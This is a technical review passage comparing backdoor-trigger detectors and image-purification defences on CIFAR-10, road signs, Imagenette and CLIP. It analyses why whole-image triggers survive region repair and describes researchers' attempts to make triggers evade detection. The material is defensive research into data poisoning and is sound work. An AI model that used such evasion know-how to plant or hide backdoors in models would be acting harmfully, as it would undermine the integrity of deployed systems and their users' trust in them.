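Cognitive Distillation flags an image if the sum of its mask values is unusually low. Huang and colleagues measured how well this works with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image has a lower sum than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows results on test images, using class scores as the output, for five networks on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

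| Trigger | Dataset | Average AUROC | Lowest for any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | CIFAR-10 | 94.72% | 77.63% |
| Cartoon blend | CIFAR-10 | 93.44% | 75.22% |
| Stripes (SIG) | CIFAR-10 | 90.90% | 72.27% |
| Smooth pattern | CIFAR-10 | 89.03% | 82.23% |
| Photo filter (Nashville) | CIFAR-10 | 97.34% | 92.05% |
| Warp, without noise mode | CIFAR-10 | 96.08% | 89.55% |
| Sample-specific noise (ISSBA) | ImageNet, 200 classes | 99.99% | 99.99% |

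On average, mask size identifies whole-image triggers about as well as it identifies patches, but some individual results are weak. With a threshold one standard deviation below the clean average, the detector caught 99.8% of blended images on ResNet-18 but only 37.6% on GoogLeNet.

Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector by making the model use every pixel of the trigger. They added a training term that pushed the gradient of the loss on triggered images towards the same value at every pixel. This enlarged the masks for the photo filter and the smooth pattern, but attack success fell to 40% or less. WaNet's attack success stayed close to 100% even though its noise mode also changed what the model relied on. The drop in attack success therefore seems to come from this training term, and an attacker may have better ways to make a model use more of the trigger.

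### Models also respond to other patterns

More than one pattern can activate a model's backdoor. Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* because Lin and colleagues had graded saliency methods by how well their maps matched the trigger's location. Ya and colleagues object that a model may have learned only part of the trigger, and a map that correctly highlights only that part would then get a low grade.

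They trained ResNet-18 models with a white square 3 pixels wide as the trigger. They then generated 1,000 candidate triggers with each of three reconstruction methods and kept as effective those whose loss was less than 1.5 times that of the real trigger. A candidate counted as a match if its overlap score with the original square was above 0.3. On CIFAR-10, only 42.2% of the effective candidates from Neural Cleanse matched, and the other two methods gave 18.8% and 10.3%. On German road signs, between 83% and 90% matched, but with a looser threshold of 0.18.

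Ya and colleagues then changed the training to make the model more selective. In each round, they searched for a strong alternative pattern unlike the original and added it to images that kept their true labels. After this training, all the effective patterns that Neural Cleanse found on CIFAR-10 matched the original square. The change also reduced clean accuracy from 91.73% to 78.33% on CIFAR-10, but only from 97.57% to 93.89% on road signs.

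Noise mode also trains the model on inputs that nearly match the trigger, with their true labels. In both cases, training determines how closely an input has to match the original trigger to activate the backdoor.

This is only indirect evidence about whole-image triggers. Ya and colleagues excluded them because a correct saliency map would have to highlight the entire image. Also, an alternative pattern shows that the model can reach the target class in another way, but not that an ordinary triggered image contains that pattern.

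### Sufficient regions and necessary regions

Huang and colleagues conclude that only a small part of a whole-image trigger is involved in the prediction. Their masks support only the weaker claim that a small part can be enough to produce the prediction. The model may still use the rest of the trigger, and may rely on it if a defence removes the part in the mask.

A region is sufficient if the trigger activates the backdoor when it is present only there. A region is necessary if removing the trigger from that region only deactivates the backdoor. A sticker that fits in one cell makes that cell both sufficient and necessary, so a defence against stickers can usually ignore the difference.

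If the backdoor on the same 7 × 7 grid instead activates whenever any 10 of the 49 cells carry the trigger, a mask of 10 cells, about 20% of the image, is sufficient. Removing those 10 cells leaves 39, and any 10 of them still activate the backdoor. To disable it, the defence must remove at least 40 cells, or 82% of the image, so that no more than 9 remain. A necessary region has to overlap every one of the roughly 8.2 billion possible sets of 10 cells.

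In general, if any $k$ of $n$ cells are enough, the smallest sufficient region has $k$ cells and the smallest necessary region has $n - k + 1$:

| Cells needed to activate the backdoor | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest necessary region |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 1 cell (2%) | 49 cells (100%) |
| Any 10 | 10 cells (20%) | 40 cells (82%) |
| Any 20 | 20 cells (41%) | 30 cells (61%) |
| Any 40 | 40 cells (82%) | 10 cells (20%) |
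| All 49 | 49 cells (100%) | 1 cell (2%) |

For a trigger like this, the smaller the mask, the more of the image the defence has to remove. A mask covering 40% of the image contains about 20 cells. If any 20 cells can activate the trigger, the defence has to remove 61% of the image to disable it. If the model needs 20 particular cells, removing any one of them is enough. A single mask can't distinguish between these cases.

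Running Cognitive Distillation twice on the same image could help to show whether the region it finds is necessary for the model's prediction or only sufficient. After the first run, a researcher would restore the clean pixels inside the mask and search again. If a second mask elsewhere also kept the prediction, the first region was sufficient but not necessary.

A detector only has to notice that a triggered image has a much smaller sufficient region than a clean image does. A locate-and-remove defence needs a necessary region, which must be small enough that the object is still recognisable after it is removed. Huang and colleagues make a related distinction between their method and an older one, Meaningful Perturbations, which looks for what to delete from a picture of a cat so that the model no longer recognises a cat.

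The same distinction may explain why attacks on VGG-16 often still worked after Lin and colleagues replaced the small area that Grad-CAM marked inside a patch. That area was clearly not necessary for those attacks to work, though it may have been sufficient.

### An experiment to measure both

A researcher who has the clean and triggered versions of each test image can put the trigger in any set of cells. One run would start with the fully triggered image and replace its cells with clean ones, one at a time. Another would start with the clean image and add triggered cells. After every step, the researcher would record attack success and recovery accuracy. The experiment would cover blended, warping, sample-specific, colour and low-frequency triggers, and would use separate WaNet models trained with and without noise mode.

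If cells are deleted or added in a random order, the two runs produce the same kinds of picture, because deleting 40 of the 49 cells from a triggered image is equivalent to keeping 9. The runs differ when a search chooses the order. At each step, the deletion run would replace the cell that lowers the target score most, to find a small necessary region, and the addition run would add the cell that raises the score most, to find a small sufficient one. A complete run takes at most 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 predictions per image, which is practical for a network like ResNet-18. Such a search can miss the best region, so it gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one.

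If any 10 cells are enough to activate the backdoor, attack success will stay high until 40 cells have been deleted, whether in the searched order or the random one. If a few particular cells matter, success will collapse early in the searched order but decline slowly in the random one. If the model needs nearly the whole trigger, deleting a few random cells will be enough to stop the attack. Region removal cannot work in the first case, but it could work in the other two.

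A real defence doesn't have the clean pixels, so the researcher should repeat the deletions with inpainting. Attack success might then stay high because inpainting restores the trigger, which would probably happen with a colour shift. Recovery accuracy would show whether the attack stops working before the object becomes unrecognisable.

No published study appears to have run this experiment in full. The closest is *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022), which deleted random squares from images and recorded clean accuracy and attack success. It compared a vision transformer with three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, German road signs and Tiny ImageNet. The triggers were a small square in a corner and ReFool, which adds a reflection across the whole picture.

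With the small square, attack success on the transformer fell sharply after only a little of the image was deleted. The transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and road signs fell only slightly, even with almost half of the image deleted. The attack withstood deletion better on the convolutional networks, and in several tests attack success rose again as more squares were deleted.

Random deletion had less effect on the reflection trigger. Doan, Lao and colleagues attribute this to the trigger being blended across the entire image, and compare it to how models can still recognise a partly hidden object. This would be expected if many different parts of the trigger are each enough to activate the backdoor. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a similar effect with patches, where extra copies of a trigger can keep a backdoor active after a defence drops some of them.

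Doan, Lao and colleagues also shuffled the squares instead of deleting them. On the transformer, clean accuracy fell sharply but the reflection trigger's attack success fell only slightly. The model evidently did not need the reflection's pieces in their original order, which suggests it could recognise the trigger from local details.

They turned these differences into a detector that counts how often the prediction changes under deletion and shuffling. On Tiny ImageNet, it detected 90.9% of the images with reflections for a vision transformer, but only 12.0% for ResNet-18. Like Cognitive Distillation, it can detect a whole-image trigger without finding anything to remove.

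The deletion tests removed squares only in random orders and did not measure recovery accuracy. A few particular squares might still be necessary for the reflection to work, since random deletion would usually miss some of them.

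## Region repair and whole-image cleaning compared on the same models

Deleting random squares shows how much damage a backdoor can tolerate, but a defence must also choose what to repair and keep the object recognisable. In their evaluation of SemPurify, Yu and colleagues tested complete defences on the same backdoored models. They compared BDMAE, which searches for suspect regions and restores them, with five defences that treat the whole image.

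The models were ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, German road signs and Imagenette, with 5% of the training images poisoned. Two of the five attacks used small patches, one of them made more robust with simulated physical transformations. The other three changed the whole image by blending in random noise at a ratio of 0.2, blending in a cartoon at 0.1, or applying a WaNet warp. The whole-image defences were SemPurify, ZIP, SampDetox, DataElixir and ShrinkPad, which simply shrinks the picture and pads the border. DataElixir cleans only the images it flags as suspicious.

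### BDMAE against patches, blends and warps

These are the results on CIFAR-10 for five of the six defences. Each entry gives attack success after the defence, then recovery accuracy. Without a defence, the models classified at least 99.62% of each attack's images as the target class.

| Trigger | BDMAE | ZIP | DataElixir | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.66% / 86.17% | 0.90% / 82.13% | 0.96% / 71.30% | 1.04% / 76.11% | 0.90% / 86.18% |
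| Patch with physical transformations | 16.14% / 77.92% | 0.80% / 86.71% | 1.02% / 72.93% | 1.06% / 79.92% | 0.11% / 90.76% |
| Blended noise | 30.51% / 30.11% | 1.60% / 58.14% | 0.97% / 64.84% | 0.72% / 69.17% | 1.17% / 82.84% |
| Blended cartoon | 97.00% / 2.80% | 1.23% / 75.82% | 0.89% / 68.14% | 1.19% / 72.79% | 2.37% / 83.16% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 57.27% / 32.58% | 9.12% / 55.79% | 2.77% / 67.51% | 0.51% / 74.27% | 1.41% / 82.08% |

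BDMAE matched SemPurify on the ordinary patch and beat it on road signs, recovering 97.72% of patched images compared with SemPurify's 92.77%. It did far worse than every cleaning method in the table against the three whole-image triggers. Sun and colleagues designed BDMAE for local triggers, so whole-image triggers are outside its stated scope.

BDMAE did worse against blended noise than its attack success rate suggests. After its repair, the model assigned 30.51% of the images to the target class, 30.11% to their true class, and about 39% to other classes. In that last group, the repair probably broke the trigger but left too much noise for the model to recognise the object. The objects were still recoverable, since SemPurify restored the true class for 82.84% of images with the same trigger. ShrinkPad showed the same kind of failure more clearly, cutting attack success under blended noise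 to 0.56% while only 36.85% of the images received their true class.

The recovery figures do not all seem to count the same images. With no defence, recovery under blended noise was 10.00% even though every attack succeeded. The recovered images must be the ones that already belonged to the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. BDMAE's recovery against the cartoon is only 2.80%, well below 10%, so its figures probably leave those images out. Including them can add almost 10 points when recovery is close to zero, but less than 2 points to a figure like SemPurify's 82.84%. This effect is much too small to explain the gap between SemPurify and BDMAE.

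BDMAE's results vary more on the other datasets. On road signs, it left 98.20% of cartoon attacks working, but only 17.67% of noise attacks and 14.64% of warp attacks. On Imagenette, 57.03% of noise attacks still worked, as did about 98.4% of warp attacks, a figure inferred from the paper's averages.

The exception is the Imagenette cartoon, a blue elephant instead of the Hello Kitty used on the smaller images. BDMAE reduced its success rate from 84.44% to 0.68%, although recovery was only 42.71%. This attack was also the weakest of the three whole-image attacks before any defence, so the backdoor may have needed more of the pattern intact to activate. If so, repairing part of the image could have been enough to stop it.

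Yu and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, against BadCLIP, an attack whose trigger is an imperceptible perturbation. With BDMAE, 35.59% of attacks still succeeded on images of everyday objects and 49.33% on photographs of pets. With SemPurify, the success rates were 0.20% and 3.20%.

### How much BDMAE changed each picture

Yu and colleagues measured how closely each defence's output resembled its input image. BDMAE's output was the most similar in most cases, with a PSNR of 40.41 for warped images, or a typical change of about 2.4 brightness levels out of 255. BDMAE altered clean images, which have no trigger, more than warped ones. Their PSNR was 30.41, or a typical change of about 7.7 levels.

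Such a small change is a bad sign in a defence against a trigger that covers the whole image. The similarity scores appear to compare the defence's output with the triggered image, not the clean original, so a defence that did nothing would score perfectly. Yu and colleagues explain that when BDMAE fails to locate a trigger, its output stays close to the triggered image and keeps the trigger. They do not state which dataset the similarity figures come from, but their discussion suggests Imagenette, where nearly all the warp attacks survived BDMAE.

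A likely reason is that BDMAE checks whether the prediction changes after hiding 75% of the picture. If the warp in the remaining quarter is enough to keep the prediction on the target class, BDMAE finds little to repair.

Blended noise had the opposite effect, giving BDMAE its lowest PSNR, 26.74 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 12 levels. This would be expected if the autoencoder could not recreate the noise and many tokens therefore looked suspicious.

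### Whole-image cleaning can leave the trigger working

Cleaning every pixel can also fail. On Imagenette, blended noise still succeeded 96.66% of the time after DataElixir and 97.71% after SampDetox, with recovery of only 3.12% and 1.90%. The attack success rate was 4.58% after ZIP and 0.28% after SemPurify. On CIFAR-10, DataElixir and SampDetox had both reduced the same kind of attack to below 1%.

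The size of the images may explain much of SampDetox's failure. Suppose that cleaning leaves a trace of the trigger with strength $a$ in each of $N$ pixels, hidden among independent random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. A detector that knows the pattern can add up the evidence from all the pixels. The trace then grows in proportion to $N$ but the errors only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

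$$\frac{N a}{\sqrt{N}\,\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,a}{\sigma}$$

With a trace of 1 brightness level and errors of 25, the ratio is 1.3 for an image 32 pixels wide and 10.2 for one 256 pixels wide. A classifier can also combine evidence from many positions, though it is not a perfect detector of this kind, so noise that hides a trigger in a small image may be too weak for a large one. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the blended noise was still visible after SampDetox. ZIP and SemPurify blur the image, which weakens independent noise directly.

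Yu and colleagues attribute several of DataElixir's weak results to its detection step, because any poisoned image that this step misses goes to the model uncleaned. They also ran DataElixir only on test images, so its 96.66% result does not show how well it cleans training sets, which is its main purpose.

Patches can also defeat whole-image cleaning if they are large enough. Yu and colleagues used a patch 2 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, and ZIP and SampDetox both reduced its success rate to about 1%. Miah and Bi used a patch 6 pixels wide, which still succeeded 100% of the time after ZIP and 98.8% after SampDetox. They suggest that the diffusion models reconstruct a patch of this size. The SemPurify comparison used very small patches, so it may understate the advantage of region repair against stickers.

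### Testing each kind of repair separately

*BDFirewall* provides a useful check from another team, because its defence combines region repair with whole-image cleaning and the paper reports what each does alone. The region-repair stage uses a network trained to outline pasted patches, then inpaints them. A second stage treats the picture as a blend, predicts the overlaid pattern and subtracts it from every pixel. The third adds weak noise everywhere and removes it with a diffusion model, much like SampDetox. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with the network PreActResNet-18:

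| Trigger | No defence | Region repair only | Overlay subtraction only | Weak noise only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 95.03% | 0.92% | 94.91% | 95.03% | 2.38% |
| Input-aware | 98.25% | 5.24% | 79.67% | 93.16% | 3.47% |
| Blended cartoon | 99.92% | 99.43% | 26.14% | 53.14% | 4.01% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 99.91% | 99.92% | 14.94% | 98.88% | 1.95% |
| Reduced colour precision (BPP) | 99.77% | 99.70% | 76.04% | 1.02% | 1.27% |
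| Warp (WaNet) | 89.71% | 89.68% | 59.73% | 1.35% | 2.77% |

Region repair nearly eliminated the patch attack but did almost nothing against the four whole-image triggers. Weak noise nearly eliminated one of those four, the warp, but barely affected the patch. However, the outlining network was trained only on pasted shapes, so it was unlikely to mark part of a warp. Its failure does not rule out that a different search might find a removable region.

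The order of the stages also matters. Applying weak noise before the other two stages raised the patch attack's success rate from 2.38% to 24.95%, because the diffusion model had smoothed the sharp edges that the outlining network relied on. A defender who wants both kinds of protection should therefore repair patches first.

The overlay stage needs clean images similar to those the classifier handles. When the researchers trained the defence's networks on CIFAR-100 and used them on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell by 5.31 points and attack success for the striped trigger rose to 8.41%. Yu and colleagues did not include this defence in their experiments and object that a defender may have no clean images from the task.

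### Conflicting results for ZIP

ZIP left 4.58% of blended-noise attacks working on Imagenette in Yu and colleagues' tests. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, who compared ZIP with their region-repair defence TRIM, report 88.12% for a Blended attack on ImageNet-10. The two datasets are probably the same, since ImageNet-10 has 9,469 training images and 3,925 others, exactly the numbers that *BDFirewall* gives for Imagenette. Results from other teams vary widely as well:

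| Test by | Dataset | Blended trigger | Attack success after ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Imagenette | Noise, ratio 0.2 | 4.58% |
| Yu and colleagues | Imagenette | Cartoon, ratio 0.1 | 15.77% |
| *BDFirewall* | Imagenette | Cartoon, ratio 0.2 | 14.42% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | ImageNet-10 | Pattern and ratio not given | 88.12% |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Noise, ratio 0.2 | 1.60% |
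| *BDFirewall* | CIFAR-10 | Cartoon, ratio 0.2 | 29.30% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | CIFAR-10 | Pattern and ratio not given | 3.62% |
| Miah and Bi | CIFAR-10 | Pattern and ratio not given | 6.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | German road signs | Noise, ratio 0.2 | 3.42% |
| Miah and Bi | German road signs | Pattern and ratio not given | 77.4% |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used ResNet-50 and poisoned 10% of the training images, while Yu and colleagues used ResNet-34 and poisoned 5%. The poisoning rate is unlikely to be the main cause, because *BDFirewall* also used 10% and reports 14.42%. The trigger is a more serious difference, because it is unclear whether Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's Blended pattern covered the whole image. ZIP left 88.12% of the Blended attacks working but only 13.23% of the patch attacks, which would be odd if the Blended pattern were just a fainter version of the solid patch.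 The pattern may therefore have covered the whole image. If it did, TRIM's result of 6.12% would be remarkable next to BDMAE's 57.03% against blended noise.

ZIP's settings may have differed too. Shi and colleagues tuned ZIP differently for blends and patches, and most of their noise attacks on Imagenette survived when the restoration stayed too close to the blurred picture. The 88.12% is in the range expected from ZIP with unsuitable settings. ZIP also lowered the clean accuracy of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's model by about 20 points, compared with less than 5 in Yu and colleagues' test. Stronger cleaning could explain the lost accuracy but should have removed more of the trigger, so unsuitable settings or a quite different trigger seems more likely.

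The disagreement on road signs looks more like a difference in how strongly ZIP cleaned the images. Miah and Bi's model kept a clean accuracy of 94.7% with ZIP, but 77.4% of the attacks still worked. In Yu and colleagues' test, clean accuracy fell to 78.85%, and only 3.42% of the attacks still worked. The networks also differed, so cleaning strength is only a partial explanation.

### Clean accuracy and computing time

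The table gives Yu and colleagues' average clean accuracy over the five attacks. They measured the times on 50 Imagenette pictures, 256 pixels wide, using one Nvidia A100 processor.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | German road signs | Imagenette | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36% | 98.08% | 86.15% | – |
| BDMAE | 88.27% | 97.34% | 80.66% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 75.66% | 81.30% | 81.25% | 1.04 |
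| DataElixir | 88.57% | 94.83% | 86.25% | 15.29 |
| SampDetox | 78.13% | 51.94% | 85.65% | 12.21 |
| SemPurify | 86.29% | 90.81% | 83.71% | 0.51 |
| ShrinkPad | 65.30% | 51.44% | 77.78% | 0.005 |

On the two sets of small images, BDMAE lowered clean accuracy by about one point or less, as expected from a method that leaves most of the picture unchanged. On Imagenette, accuracy fell by 5.5 points, more than twice the drop with SemPurify. DataElixir preserved clean images well because it leaves unflagged ones unchanged, but it was the slowest. SemPurify needs about 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with under half a gigabyte for BDMAE.

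SampDetox's collapse on road signs may come from how Yu and colleagues set it up. Miah and Bi report an average clean accuracy of 87.5% for SampDetox on the same dataset, and 92.9% for ZIP. SampDetox came with a diffusion model for CIFAR-10, and *BDFirewall* had to train new ones for its other datasets. A diffusion model trained on unsuitable images would badly damage road signs.

Cleaning can be fast. On CIFAR-10, Miah and Bi's Lite-BD took 0.05 seconds per image with its faster enlarging network, compared with 1.70 seconds for ZIP and 6.17 seconds for SampDetox.

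Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that TRIM with Stable Diffusion takes a little over 7 seconds per ImageNet-10 picture. That total is hard to reconcile with the 5.87 seconds they give for one reconstruction. A picture has about 51 candidate segments, and even after 1,000 images about 28% of the segments, or about 14 per picture, still need inpainting. Reconstructing those one at a time would take more than 80 seconds. A lighter version of TRIM uses a smaller segmentation network and Telea's formula, which each take about 0.02 seconds, but its accuracy on large pictures is unclear.

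### Triggers and settings that the comparison leaves out

Yu and colleagues compared their own method, SemPurify, with other people's, so they had the most reason to get its settings right. SemPurify's results are not entirely consistent. For the warp on Imagenette, the main comparison gives an attack success of 1.21% and a recovery accuracy of 82.34%, while a later test of the same full method gives 1.55% and 76.91%. The difference is small compared with BDMAE's 98.4%, but larger than some of the gaps between the cleaning methods.

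Yu and colleagues also used a different warp from the one Nguyen and Tran designed. They set the control grid to the size of the image, so a picture 32 pixels wide had 32 × 32 control points instead of 4 × 4. As in Huang and colleagues' tests, this warp is closer to fine noise than to a smooth stretch. Blurring should undo it more easily, so the result may overstate how well ZIP and SemPurify work. It also provides little evidence about whether BDMAE could disable a smooth warp learned with noise mode.

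Sample-specific noise, colour shifts and low-frequency patterns are missing. *BDFirewall* reports results for ZIP and SampDetox on two of these trigger types. On Imagenette, ISSBA's sample-specific noise succeeded 5.96% of the time after ZIP and 1.59% after SampDetox, with recovery accuracies of 70.19% and 80.04%. Weak, image-specific noise therefore seems easy for whole-image cleaning to disable.

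Smooth low-frequency triggers were the hardest to remove. On Imagenette, 97.61% of these attacks still worked after ZIP and 96.80% after SampDetox. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 77.91% and 44.16%, close to those of Miah and Bi. Two independent teams therefore contradict the single-digit rates that the SampDetox paper reported for both methods. The full *BDFirewall* defence, which includes overlay subtraction, left only 4.41% on CIFAR-10 and 1.24% on Imagenette. Estimating the added pattern can evidently remove triggers that survive blurring and weak noise.

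None of these teams ran BDMAE against ISSBA or a low-frequency trigger, and none tested any defence against a photo filter or a uniform colour shift.
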